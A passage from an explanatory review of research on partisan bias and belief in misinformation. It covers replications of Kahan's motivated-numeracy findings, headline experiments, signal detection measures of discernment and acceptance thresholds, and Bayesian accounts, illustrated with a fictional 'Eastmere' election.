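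### What happened when others tried it

Later studies have found the partisan gap fairly consistently, but most haven't found that it grows with numeracy. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning but no sign that numerate people did more of it. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) found a partisan gap that didn't depend on numeracy. Its more numerate participants were more accurate on both political and neutral problems. An Australian study of climate risk did reproduce Kahan's pattern.

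Kahan's side disputed the failed replications. A guest post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's replication was convincing. Kahan and Peters argued that a test needed a large sample of typical Americans, not a small sample of people who were easy to recruit.

Two much larger studies followed. Persson and colleagues (2021) published their plan in advance, then repeated the experiment with 3,000 people. According to Yu and Opfer, this replication found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand count the result as mixed, but Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the replication, say in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* that it did not succeed.

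Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed the complaint about samples in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, after checking with one of Kahan's co-authors that the panel was good enough. They kept the original numbers but spread them over five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

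Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. More numerate participants did better, by almost the same margin for unwelcome answers as for welcome ones. On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points for people in the lower half on numeracy and 2 points for those in the upper half. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance. Taxation was the only topic where the gap was larger among more numerate people, as Kahan had found, and that could have been chance too.

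This is the best test of the numeracy claim so far, and the results didn't support it. They gave more support to the weaker claim. The partisan gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing beliefs about the topic, so those beliefs, at least as the survey measured them, don't explain most of the gap.

In their own experiment with 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk, Yu and Opfer also found no clear sign that numeracy widened the gap between left and right. But when they sorted people by their prior opinion on the question, numerate participants were better at reading data that agreed with that opinion and worse at reading data that didn't. The same thing happened with the skin cream, on which no party has a position. That looks more like Kahan's description of confirmation bias than like loyalty to a side. However, they hadn't originally planned this analysis,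 and their participants got only about half the answers right, which is what guessing would produce.

### Politics and truth in the news

Few people see tables of crime figures in their feeds, so headlines are a more realistic test. In *When Politics Trumps Truth*, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues used 24 headlines for or against Donald Trump. Half were real, and the researchers invented the rest, making some outlandish and others merely false. Their main sample included 862 people who supported or opposed Trump. Each person rated some of the headlines from 1 to 5 for how likely the events were to be true.

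Participants rated real headlines 0.51 points higher than fake ones, and headlines that suited their politics 1.17 points higher than those that didn't. In the model that compared the two influences directly, political fit affected belief 2.2 times as much as truth did. It affected willingness to share 3.7 times as much. On average, participants believed fake headlines that suited their politics 0.65 points more than real headlines that didn't. The researchers call this concordance-over-truth bias, where "concordance" means political fit. Trump's supporters and opponents showed it equally when judging what was true.

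These results seem to contradict the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which a headline's truth affected accuracy judgements far more than its politics did. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of headlines. Truth will have a larger measured effect when the fakes are easy to spot, and politics will when every item flatters or insults Trump, so neither result shows how much each matters for news in general.

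Schwalbe and colleagues also found that the partisan gap was wider for real headlines (1.27 points) than for fake ones (1.07). Politics had more effect on whether participants doubted unwelcome truths or accepted welcome ones than on whether they believed fake stories. A study that used only false stories would not detect this effect, which in Eastmere would include a Dale supporter refusing to believe that Marsh's office burned down.

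The study gives Kahan's stronger claim some support. Concordance-over-truth bias was 0.52 of a standard deviation for people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.40 for people who scored low. But the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. A large partisan gap also doesn't show whether people's wishes or their prior beliefs produced it.

### Paying people to be right

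In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested whether motives affect how people judge political headlines. They ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans and offered some of them up to a dollar for judging the headlines correctly. The payment reduced the partisan gap by about 30%, mainly by making people more willing to accept true news that favoured the other party. This fits Schwalbe and colleagues' finding that the gap was wider for real headlines.

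Paying people a dollar gives them no information about whether a story is true, and it doesn't change what they have learned over the years about the two parties. If the gap came entirely from knowledge and prior beliefs, paying people should not change it. The part that disappears must come from something a payment can change, such as which answer people are hoping for, how hard they try, or whether they say what they think.

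In another condition, Rathje and colleagues paid people to identify headlines their political allies would like. These people became less accurate at judging what was true. Thinking about their own side's approval seems to make people somewhat less accurate by itself, as Van Bavel and Pereira's model predicts, and people on social media have reason to think about it often.

The 30% is an imperfect measure of motivated reasoning. Some of it may reflect lazy thinking, since paying people to be right gives them a reason to think more carefully. Some may also reflect insincere answers that the payment itself encourages. A Trump supporter who distrusts the mainstream press can still guess which headlines a university researcher will mark as true, and give those answers to earn the money.

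The remaining 70% is just as hard to interpret. Honest differences in belief may not account for all of it, because a dollar might not outweigh years of party loyalty. Motivated reasoning may also have shaped people's beliefs long before the survey. Someone who has spent ten years accepting every unflattering story about Democrats now sincerely finds the next one plausible, and a payment during the survey won't change that.

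### People who don't mean it

Partisan cheerleading is giving a survey answer that supports one's side without believing that answer. A Marsh supporter who ticks "definitely true" under the riot video may mean only that she can't stand Dale.

Van Bavel and Pereira mention a survey in which Trump's supporters were more likely than other people to mistake a photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration for one of Trump's in 2017. That could be an honest error, since Obama's crowd was larger and Trump's supporters may have expected a large crowd at his. But Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who ran the survey, also showed other participants the two photographs without saying which was which and asked which had more people in it. The answer was obvious, yet 15% of Trump's voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Clinton's. Most of that 15% had presumably recognised the photographs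 and chose the wrong one to show support for Trump.

Paying people for correct answers reduces cheerleading as well as motivated reasoning, because either one can lose them money. Van Bavel and Pereira accept this, and write that the success of such payments may reflect "simply motivated expression". In an experiment by John Bullock and colleagues, the partisan gap in answers to factual questions about politics shrank sharply when the researchers paid people for correct answers and a little less for admitting that they didn't know. This suggests that many of the partisan answers came from people who had no firm belief either way and gave their party's answer.

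Evidence might correct someone who sincerely believes a fake video of a riot, but a fact-check tells a cheerleader, who only claims to believe it to support her side, nothing she doesn't already know. Her post still misleads other people just as effectively. Because cheerleaders also give pollsters answers they don't believe, surveys that take every answer at face value will exaggerate how far apart the two sides' beliefs are. Someone who privately asks a chatbot whether the video is real has less reason to pretend, so an AI assistant will probably hear from fewer cheerleaders than a pollster does.

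### What each version needs

The weaker version of the account, shared by Kunda and by Van Bavel and Pereira, claims only that partisans sincerely believe different things, at least partly because of what they want. It is compatible with everything in the case for lazy thinking, including Bago and colleagues' finding that time to reconsider improved people's judgement without shrinking the partisan gap. The payment experiments and the 8.1-point gap in Stagnaro and colleagues' data both favour this version. Its weakness is the claim about what people want, because an unmeasured difference in prior beliefs would produce the same gap. Hubeny and colleagues tested this possibility in an experiment.

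Kahan's version also predicts that the gap grows as people reflect more, so a steady gap, however large, counts against it. The numeracy replications so far are mostly against his claim, though pooled results from headline studies are more favorable. The two versions also lead to different advice. If only the weaker one is right, asking Marsh's supporters to think harder about the riot video is safe, even if it doesn't reduce their bias. But if Kahan is right, the most thoughtful of them may find better reasons to believe the riot happened.

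## Why the same data seem to support both sides

Researchers on both sides of this dispute have often relied on the same data. Pennycook and Rand drew their 2019 conclusion from how well participants told true headlines from false ones, while their critics point to how lenient the same participants were towards headlines that favoured their own political side. Much of the argument is about which of these to examine for partisan bias. Signal detection theory helps by measuring each separately.

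### Hits, false alarms and a threshold

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. With news, the signal is truth. Calling a true item true is a hit, and calling a false item true is a false alarm. Calling a true item false is a miss, and calling a false item false is a correct rejection.

Believing a fake is a false alarm, meaning that someone judges a false item to be true. Someone may make many false alarms because they can't tell true from false, or because they call nearly everything true. The share of true items they accept helps distinguish between these two explanations.

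The theory assumes that every item strikes a person as more or less convincing. True items are more convincing on average, but some fakes are very convincing and some true stories sound absurd, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The person sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and calls everything above it true. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

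The acceptance threshold is measured from the midpoint between them:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of true items the person calls true, and FA is the share of false items the person calls true. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so a share of one half becomes 0. If d′ is 0, the person can't tell true from false. A negative c means a lenient threshold, and a positive c a strict one.

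Suppose a Marsh supporter judges many posts about the Eastmere election. Of the posts that favour Marsh, she calls 80% of the true ones true, and 40% of the false ones. Of the posts that favour Dale, she calls 60% of the true ones true, and 20% of the false ones.

| Posts | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent (favour Marsh) | .80 | .40 | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
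| Incongruent (favour Dale) | .60 | .20 | 0.253 | −0.842 | 1.10 | +0.29 |

She is equally good at telling true posts from false ones whichever side they favour, but a post that favours Dale has to be much more convincing before she will accept it. Her partisan bias is the difference between her thresholds for the two sides, nearly 0.6. A researcher who measured only discernment would conclude that politics made no difference to her.

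If she kept her discernment but lost her bias, with a neutral threshold (c = 0) for every post, she would accept about 71% of the true posts and 29% of the false ones, whichever side they favoured. With her bias, she accepts 40% of the fakes that favour one side and 20% of those that favour the other, which averages 30%. So her bias mostly affects which fakes she believes and has almost no effect on how many.

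The theory also corrects a flaw in the simpler measure of discernment, which subtracts belief in false items from belief in true ones. Someone with the same d′ of 1.10 but a very strict threshold (c = 1) would accept about a third of true posts and 6% of false ones. The gap is about 26 points, compared with 42 at a neutral threshold, even though this person is just as able to tell true posts from false ones. People who reject nearly everything look undiscerning on the simple measure because they accept too few posts of either kind for the gap to be large.

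### Gawronski's objection

Pennycook and Rand argued that partisan loyalty should make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favour their own side. Gawronski replied in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* (2021) that loyalty needn't affect that ability at all.

His point is easiest to see with an extreme partisan who calls every congruent headline true and every incongruent headline false. This person's discernment is zero for both kinds of headline. A researcher who compares discernment between the two kinds would find no difference, and so no sign of bias, even though the person's answers depend entirely on whether the headlines suit their politics.

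Gawronski argued that researchers should look for partisan bias in overall belief, meaning how much people believe headlines of one kind, true and false together. Pennycook and Rand had published the relevant data in their review, which pooled 14 studies with 15,442 participants. In standardised units, political congruence raised overall belief by about .70, which was the largest effect in their figure, although they had played it down. The effect of cognitive reflection on discernment was about .45.

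The two numbers don't show how much of the blame each factor deserves, because one compares the same people's answers to two kinds of headline and the other compares more reflective people with less reflective ones. The .70 also depends on how strongly the researchers' headlines favoured one party. Still, the partisan gap is too large to call negligible.

In the same review, Pennycook and Rand (2021) described overall belief as akin to "bias" in signal detection theory, and their abstract mentions that people believe congruent news more. But they didn't think this was what made people fall for fakes. *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (Pennycook and Rand, 2021), their reply in the same journal, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, covers only whether people can tell fake news from real news, as its title indicates. Under that definition, bias has to appear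 in discernment, which was no worse for congruent headlines.

Each side is right about the quantity it chose to measure. But Pennycook and Rand's 2019 conclusion was about why people "fall for fake news", and whether someone believes a particular fake depends on their threshold for accepting news as true as well as their discernment. Gawronski's definition is better for that question, though it doesn't explain why the threshold changes. Gawronski agreed with Pennycook and Rand that people might accept news that fits their views more readily without any motivated reasoning.

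### The 2019 data again

Gawronski had already helped to test this, with Batailler, Brannon and colleagues. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, they used the data from Pennycook and Rand's two 2019 studies to calculate d′ and c for each participant, separately for congruent and incongruent headlines. They could then test separately three predictions that the original analysis had combined: that reflection raises d′, that c is lower for congruent headlines, and that, as Kahan expects, the gap in c widens as CRT scores rise.

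The table shows their results for the two studies combined. Each percentage is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains.

| | Discernment (d′) | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | Better (2.6%) | Slightly stricter (0.4%) |
| Congruent headline | Better (1.0%) | More lenient (4.0%) |
| Higher CRT score and congruent headline together | CRT helps very slightly more (0.1%) | No detectable effect |

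Reflective people were better at telling true news from false, as Pennycook and Rand had said. But people were also partisan, and the partisan effect was larger. Reflective people were just as partisan as others. The data that Pennycook and Rand had summed up as "lazy, not biased" fit "lazy and biased" at least as well.

When Batailler and colleagues used d′, people were still somewhat more discerning about congruent headlines, so the flaw in simple subtraction doesn't account for that part of the original finding. Reflective people also tended to call more headlines false, including true ones, so a small part of what looks like skill at spotting fakes is general suspicion.

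None of these effects is large, and they are based on imprecise individual scores. In the 2019 studies, each participant saw only five or six true headlines and as many false ones for each side, so changing one answer could change a score considerably. Batailler and colleagues also had to convert the four-point accuracy ratings to true or false.

They also reanalysed two other experiments, in which Pennycook and colleagues had shown people some headlines twice. Like partisanship, repetition mainly affected people's threshold for calling a headline true. People were more willing to call a headline true if they had seen it before, whether or not it was, but their ability to tell true headlines from false ones barely changed.

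### Four new experiments

Most studies of fake news show false headlines with the name of a dubious website and true ones with the name of a mainstream outlet, so participants can do well by recognising the outlet and ignoring the story. Gawronski, Ng and Luke removed the names in four experiments with 2,423 people, reported in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. They used 60 headlines, with equal numbers of true and false ones favouring Democrats and Republicans, and published their predictions in advance.

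The first experiment had 373 participants. Half said whether each headline was true, and half said whether they would share it. Those judging truth were equally discerning about congruent and incongruent headlines, as in the Eastmere example, but had a much lower threshold for believing congruent ones. Those deciding what to share had just as much partisan bias and showed no measurable discernment between true and false headlines, even though they shared fewer headlines than the other group believed.

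In the second experiment, 730 people either gave their initial reaction within seven seconds or took as long as they liked. Those who took their time were slightly better at telling true from false, but their partisan bias was about the same. Bago and colleagues had found this too, but their participants could see the outlets' names and might have used the extra time to consider the source. Participants in this experiment had only the claim to consider.

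The third experiment tried to alter partisan bias. Before judging headlines, 751 people wrote about why a personal value mattered to them or about a time they had failed to live up to it. Gawronski and colleagues reasoned that people who felt bad about themselves would show more partisan bias if the bias protects self-esteem, and less if it comes from confidence in existing beliefs. The writing task changed how people felt but had no overall effect on their partisan bias.

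In the fourth, 569 people decided which headlines they would share, and half of them first had to say whether each one was true. The researchers expected this to improve discernment without changing partisan bias. It improved discernment a little but reduced partisan bias more, mainly because people became more selective about sharing headlines that suited their politics. Thinking for longer, by contrast, didn't make people less partisan about what they believed. That difference fits the distraction account of sharing.

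Across the four experiments, congruence accounted for 40% to 51% of the relevant variation in thresholds, while time to think accounted for about 1% of the variation in discernment. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, partly because the two effects were measured differently. Each person judged both congruent and incongruent headlines, which cancels out differences between people and makes the effect of congruence stand out. The effect of time to think had to be measured by comparing different groups of people. The researchers also chose headlines that clearly favoured one party, which would make the effect of congruence larger.

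Gawronski and colleagues compared discernment and partisan bias more directly by testing which better predicts whether a person will believe a fake. They measured both on half of the headlines, then used each person's scores to predict how many false headlines that person accepted in the other half. Partisan bias was the stronger and more consistent predictor. Like the Marsh supporter, people with more partisan bias believed more of the fakes that favored their own side and fewer of those that favored the other.

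### What the pooled studies agree on

Two large meta-analyses have since combined studies of this kind. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) analysed 256,337 individual true-or-false judgements by 11,561 Americans. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay) covered 194,438 people in 40 countries, but used average ratings from each study, so it couldn't calculate d′ and c for every study. Its measure of scepticism compares how far people fall short of fully accepting true news with how far they fall short of fully rejecting false news. Where Pfänder and Altay had raw data, d′ and c gave similar results.

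| | Sultan and colleagues | Pfänder and Altay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 experiments, all in the US | 67 articles, 40 countries |
| Can people tell true from false? | Yes, with about 68% of answers correct | Yes, by a wide margin (d = 1.12) |
| Do people discern congruent news better? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Are people more inclined to accept congruent news? | Yes | Yes, with incongruent news meeting 0.78 more scepticism |
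| Do people lean towards "true" or "false" overall? | Neither | Slightly towards "false" (d = 0.32) |
| Do reflective people discern better? | Yes | Not examined |
| Are reflective people more partisan? | Yes, by a small amount | Not examined |

The two teams agree on the pattern in the Eastmere example, where politics shifts people's thresholds but changes their discernment little. This counts against both Pennycook and Rand's view that partisan bias plays little part and the impression that partisans can no longer recognise a true story. In the 22 articles for which Pfänder and Altay had individual answers, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news.

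Sultan and colleagues found that people with high CRT scores were clearly better at telling true from false, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. But congruence also shifted their thresholds more than it did for people with low scores, as Kahan would expect. A person can be both more discerning and more partisan because the two are measured separately.

The support for Kahan is weak. Sultan and colleagues found that more analytical people are more susceptible to partisan bias, but they advise caution because the effect is small. *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, reports the finding without qualification. Sultan and colleagues point out that the effect's size could explain why some earlier studies missed it, but not why the largest ones did. Batailler and colleagues had found no such effect in more than 3,400 people,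 and the numeracy replications mostly went against it.

Another possible explanation is that some people in online surveys click through without reading. Their random answers don't depend on whether a headline is true or whom it favours, so they will look both undiscerning and unbiased. They will probably also do badly on the CRT, in which case high scorers will look more discerning and more partisan simply because they read the headlines. Sultan and colleagues found much better discernment among participants from Mechanical Turk than among those from Lucid, and suggested that careless clicking might be one reason. Nobody has shown that careless clicking accounts for the link between reflection and bias, but it would produce a small effect of this kind.

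### Which people are most partisan

If partisan bias matters this much, it would help to know who is most biased. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured 15 traits in 274 American Democrats and Republicans, who then judged 80 political headlines. They repeated the study with 222 people, most of them British, using claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In this second study, "congruent" meant in line with a person's view of the vaccines.

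In both studies, people were more discerning if they did well on the CRT or said they welcomed evidence against their own opinions. They were less discerning if they found deep meaning in randomly generated sentences or tended to suspect conspiracies.

No trait reliably predicted partisan bias. If people are partisan to protect their self-esteem or their place in a group, insecure people and those who identify strongly with like-minded others might be expected to show more bias, but in the political study those correlations were practically zero. If bias comes from firm beliefs, narcissists, who tend to be overconfident, should show more of it and intellectually humble people less, but neither link was reliable. Reflection had a correlation of .11 with partisan bias, in the direction Sultan and colleagues found but too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The measure of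 bias was reasonably consistent across headlines, so noise is unlikely to explain all of these null results. Partisan bias varies a good deal between people, but psychologists don't yet know what predicts it.

The 2023 experiments had compared only discernment and partisan bias as predictors of belief in fakes. Hubeny and colleagues added a third, each person's overall threshold, which is their readiness to call any headline true, whichever side it favours. In the political study it was the strongest of the three. Many of the people who believe the most fakes call a lot of headlines true without being especially undiscerning or partisan. As a result, they are also right about more of the true headlines.

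### Doubting what is true

People in these studies rejected true claims more often than they accepted false ones, although most worry about misinformation is about people believing fakes. In Hubeny and colleagues' political study, participants rejected 54% of the true headlines and accepted 28% of the false ones. For the vaccine claims, the figures were 34% and 24%.

Politics seems to increase doubt more than credulity. Pfänder and Altay found that people had no clear lean towards calling news true or false when it matched their politics, but leaned well towards calling it false when it didn't. This suggests that people judge their own side's news fairly evenly and are too sceptical of the other side's. Schwalbe and colleagues found a wider partisan gap for real headlines than for fake ones, which is consistent with this.

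The balance between true and false news outside the laboratory makes the doubt more important still. Researchers usually show people equal numbers of true and false headlines, but Pfänder and Altay note that people encounter far more true news than false. Suppose the Marsh supporter sees 100 posts that favour Marsh and 100 that favour Dale, and that 95 of each hundred are true. At the rates in the table above, this is what she believes:

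| | True posts believed | False posts believed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour Marsh | 76 of 95 | 2 of 5 |
| Favour Dale | 57 of 95 | 1 of 5 |

Her bias distorts her picture of the election mostly through true stories. It leads her to believe 19 more true stories that favour Marsh than true stories that favour Dale, but only one more fake. If half the posts were false, as in most experiments, the two gaps would be the same size. The 95% share of true posts is an assumption, but the conclusion holds whenever true posts greatly outnumber false ones.

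This is a count of mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. One fabricated report of a riot that sends people out looking for revenge could do more harm than a reader's disbelief in 19 true stories. Also, someone who has never heard of an event and sees only a one-line headline about it has some reason to doubt it, and answering "false" in a survey may express only that doubt.

The general tendency to doubt true news also depends on which news researchers choose. They usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick claims that are clearly false. In three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection, researchers took headlines from news sites as they appeared and had them checked at the time. The 10,170 participants in those studies were worse at telling true news from false and tended to believe too much. Sultan and colleagues found no overall tendency in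 either direction. The evidence for extra doubt about incongruent news is stronger than the evidence that people doubt true news in general.

Pictures seem to increase scepticism. Pfänder and Altay found more of it in studies that showed headlines with an image than in studies that showed text alone, but no difference in discernment. The studies differed in other ways too, and people may have been reacting to the look of a social media post more than to the picture. Still, the result goes against the common assumption that adding a picture makes people believe more.

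This affects how researchers should test a remedy. If people believe fewer fakes after a lesson or a warning, they may have become better at telling true from false, or just more suspicious of everything. Sultan and colleagues cite work by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that people who seemed to have learned to spot misinformation had just started calling more items false. In Eastmere, most of Dale's supporters already doubt the riot video, so a warning that made them more suspicious would help little with the video and would make them more likely to doubt that Marsh's office burned down.

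## Is partisan bias a motive or a difference in prior beliefs?

People can disagree along party lines simply because they know different things. Suppose a clip turns up in Eastmere showing someone in a Dale badge tearing down Marsh's posters. A Marsh supporter has noticed posters vanishing from her street, so before watching she puts the probability that Dale's campaign is behind it at 60%. A Dale supporter has spent weeks canvassing with the campaign's volunteers and never heard of them doing this, so he puts it at 10%. Suppose also that neither cares which answer is right.

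Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each should change their mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the posterior is what a person believes after seeing the evidence. Say that such a clip is four times as likely to appear if the campaign is tearing down posters as if it isn't. (It proves nothing by itself, since anyone can buy a badge or generate a video.)

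| Viewer | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the clip | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh supporter | 60% | 6 to 4 | 24 to 4 | 86% |
| Dale supporter | 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

If a researcher now asks whether the claim is true, she says yes and he says no. Both gave the clip the same weight and moved towards believing the claim, but the gap between them grew from 50 points to 55. Their disagreement looks partisan, and it may even look as if the evidence polarised them, though neither of them reasoned badly.

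A difference in acceptance thresholds (c) can arise in the same way, because it makes sense to accept a story more readily if stories of that kind are usually true. The Marsh supporter, for example, had a partisan bias of nearly 0.6. Given how well she can tell true posts from false ones, her two thresholds would maximise her accuracy if 58% of the posts favouring Marsh and 42% of those favouring Dale were true. A fairly modest belief that Marsh's side is more honest would therefore account for all of her bias.

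### Why the usual experiments can't tell

People with different priors should respond differently to the same information, and their responses can easily be mistaken for motivated reasoning. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) trace this problem back at least to a 1993 paper by Koehler.

Random assignment doesn't separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everybody but vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. Both designs change what the participant would like to be true and how well the information fits what the participant already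 believes, and either change could affect the answer.

In a 2013 experiment, Kahan told participants that the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures open-mindedness. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. People on both the left and the right thought the test more valid when told that the higher scorers shared their side's view of climate change, and the gap between left and right was widest among those who did best on the test. Partisan loyalty could explain this result, but so could prior beliefs. Someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming has an honest reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics score higher.

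The handgun problem has the same weakness, because a numerate liberal might go on to do the division out of surprise at the first answer rather than dislike of it. Kahan knew of this problem, and in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* he proposed a design meant to separate motivated reasoning from truth-seeking updating. He and his critics disagree about whether switching the conclusion is enough to solve it. Stagnaro and colleagues' adjustment for existing beliefs helps, but a survey can measure only a little of what someone knows about gun control.

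Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much to separate the two explanations either. In *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (2026), 38 Australians kept diaries during the 2025 federal election and explained why they had judged 254 items to be misinformation. Their most common reason, at 28%, was that the claim contradicted what they already knew, followed by perceived bias at 22%. Both someone reasoning from honest priors and one of Kunda's motivated reasoners would give those reasons. Even the APA consensus statement doesn't separate the two explanations, since it describes bias from a person's prior beliefs as "motivated cognition".

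### Trust in a source

The same problem arises with people's trust in sources. Suppose an unfamiliar account posts that Dale's campaign is tearing down posters, and that both viewers, who haven't seen the clip, think the account is as likely as not to be reliable. A reliable account is always right about such things, and an unreliable one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the Marsh supporter should now be 55% sure that the account is reliable and the Dale supporter only 17%. He can trust it less without holding a grudge, because it posted something he had good reason to think false, and unreliable accounts are the ones that post false claims. When it posts again, she will give the post more weight than he does, and a researcher who sees only their reactions to the second post may attribute the difference to partisanship.

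One climate sceptic may dismiss a scientific report because he wants to remain a sceptic, while another wants the truth but has little trust in scientists. Both end up with the same belief. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. Nearly all the climate studies they examined are consistent with either explanation. They conclude that this evidence can't settle which is right, but not that motivated reasoning is rare.

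Even a backfire effect, in which people move away from what a message tells them, could reflect either a motive or prior beliefs. In one experiment, three of eight messages calling for government action on climate change left Republicans less supportive of it. Some of the Republicans may have been thinking of counterarguments. But a listener who thinks a politician is well informed and has opposite goals can reasonably treat that politician's support for a policy as evidence against it.

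*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* suggests that trust can partly explain partisan judgements without any motive. Its mathematical model predicts how people will revise a belief based on how they see a political source's expertise and the direction and strength of its bias. In two studies its predictions were fairly accurate, although it has no term for what people want to believe. It also correctly predicted that sources are more persuasive when they speak against their own side. These results don't rule out motives, since people's opinions of who is biased may themselves be partisan. In *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, Millar (2023) argues that people's greater confidence in their own side explains much of their belief in misinformation, and disputes the standard accounts of what is irrational about it.

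### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

One remedy is to measure people's priors and fix the strength of the evidence, so that Bayes' rule gives a correct updated belief to compare with their own. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true, such as the claim that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three (a likelihood ratio of 2). They later rated every statement again. Someone who started at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%.

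Participants showed little sign of changing their beliefs too much after welcome signals or too little after unwelcome ones. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the Bayesian answer (a rank correlation of −.20 between score and distance from it). The correlation was similar (−.18) in a second study, in which 1,004 people had to estimate for themselves how often the signals were right. As Kahan would expect, reflective people responded more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than less reflective people did. But less reflective people had, if anything, leaned against their own side, so the difference mostly brought reflective people closer to the Bayesian answer.

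Tappin and his colleagues measured beliefs instead of opinions about the evidence because people can criticize evidence and still change their beliefs in response to it. In a 1987 study by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. A study that recorded only their criticism would have missed that change.

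The experiment left little room for motivated reasoning, though. A single word on a screen is hard to reinterpret, and none of the statements concerned an entrenched issue such as gun control. In the second study, a participant who trusted the signals less after an unwelcome one would also have changed the benchmark, which would have hidden some of the bias. Both studies also took people's priors as given, regardless of how those priors had formed.

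### News with nothing to learn from it

Michael Thaler argues in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) that such designs also lack statistical power, because people tend to underreact to all new information, welcome or not, and this can hide a small effect of motive. He instead gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing.

About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime under Obama and racial discrimination in hiring. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message that the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Someone who thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely should expect either message as much from True News as from Fake News, so the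 likelihood ratio is 1. This design avoids the problem in the Eastmere example, where the two viewers had expected the unfamiliar account's post to different degrees.

Participants nevertheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The difference was significant on eight of the nine political topics when each was tested separately, and it was larger for stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics fell in between. On the political topics, people even trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that would have corrected them. Thaler repeated the experiment on a new sample a year later and got the same main results.

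Thaler's results are strong evidence that motives affect how much people trust news, even when their priors give them no reason to prefer either message. People may misstate their midpoint, though. A Republican who privately thinks crime rose a great deal under Obama might give a more moderate figure to seem reasonable, and then he would expect the message "the answer is higher". Thaler tested several explanations of this sort and judged them unlikely to account for the results.

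In his model, the motive works like an extra piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) likewise adds the value of a conclusion to a Bayesian account of how people form beliefs. If the ratings in Thaler's experiment were centred on 50%, a gap of 9 points corresponds to a motive of about 1.2 for welcome conclusions and 1 ÷ 1.2 for unwelcome ones. With a motive of that size, the Marsh supporter who saw the poster clip would end at 88% instead of 86%, and the Dale supporter at 27% instead of 31%. The gap between them would grow from 55 points to 61, so most of it would still come from their priors.

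A small bias can add up, however. Suppose two people on opposite sides both start out 50% confident in a claim, then see ten items that are no evidence either way. If each person treats every item as slight support for their own side, shifting the odds by a factor of 1.2, they end at about 86% and 14%. Real people may not be so consistent, but prior beliefs that look unbiased today could have built up this way. If so, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process.

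### Changing the order

Real news rarely tells people only that the truth lies above or below their best guess, so Little and Nunnari designed a test that uses ordinary political information. It relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, two people who start with the same beliefs and receive the same evidence should end with the same beliefs, whatever order the evidence comes in. A motivated reasoner's conclusions might depend on the order. Someone who already knows that her party backs a proposal may judge the arguments for it more favourably, while someone who reads the arguments first doesn't yet know which set to favour.

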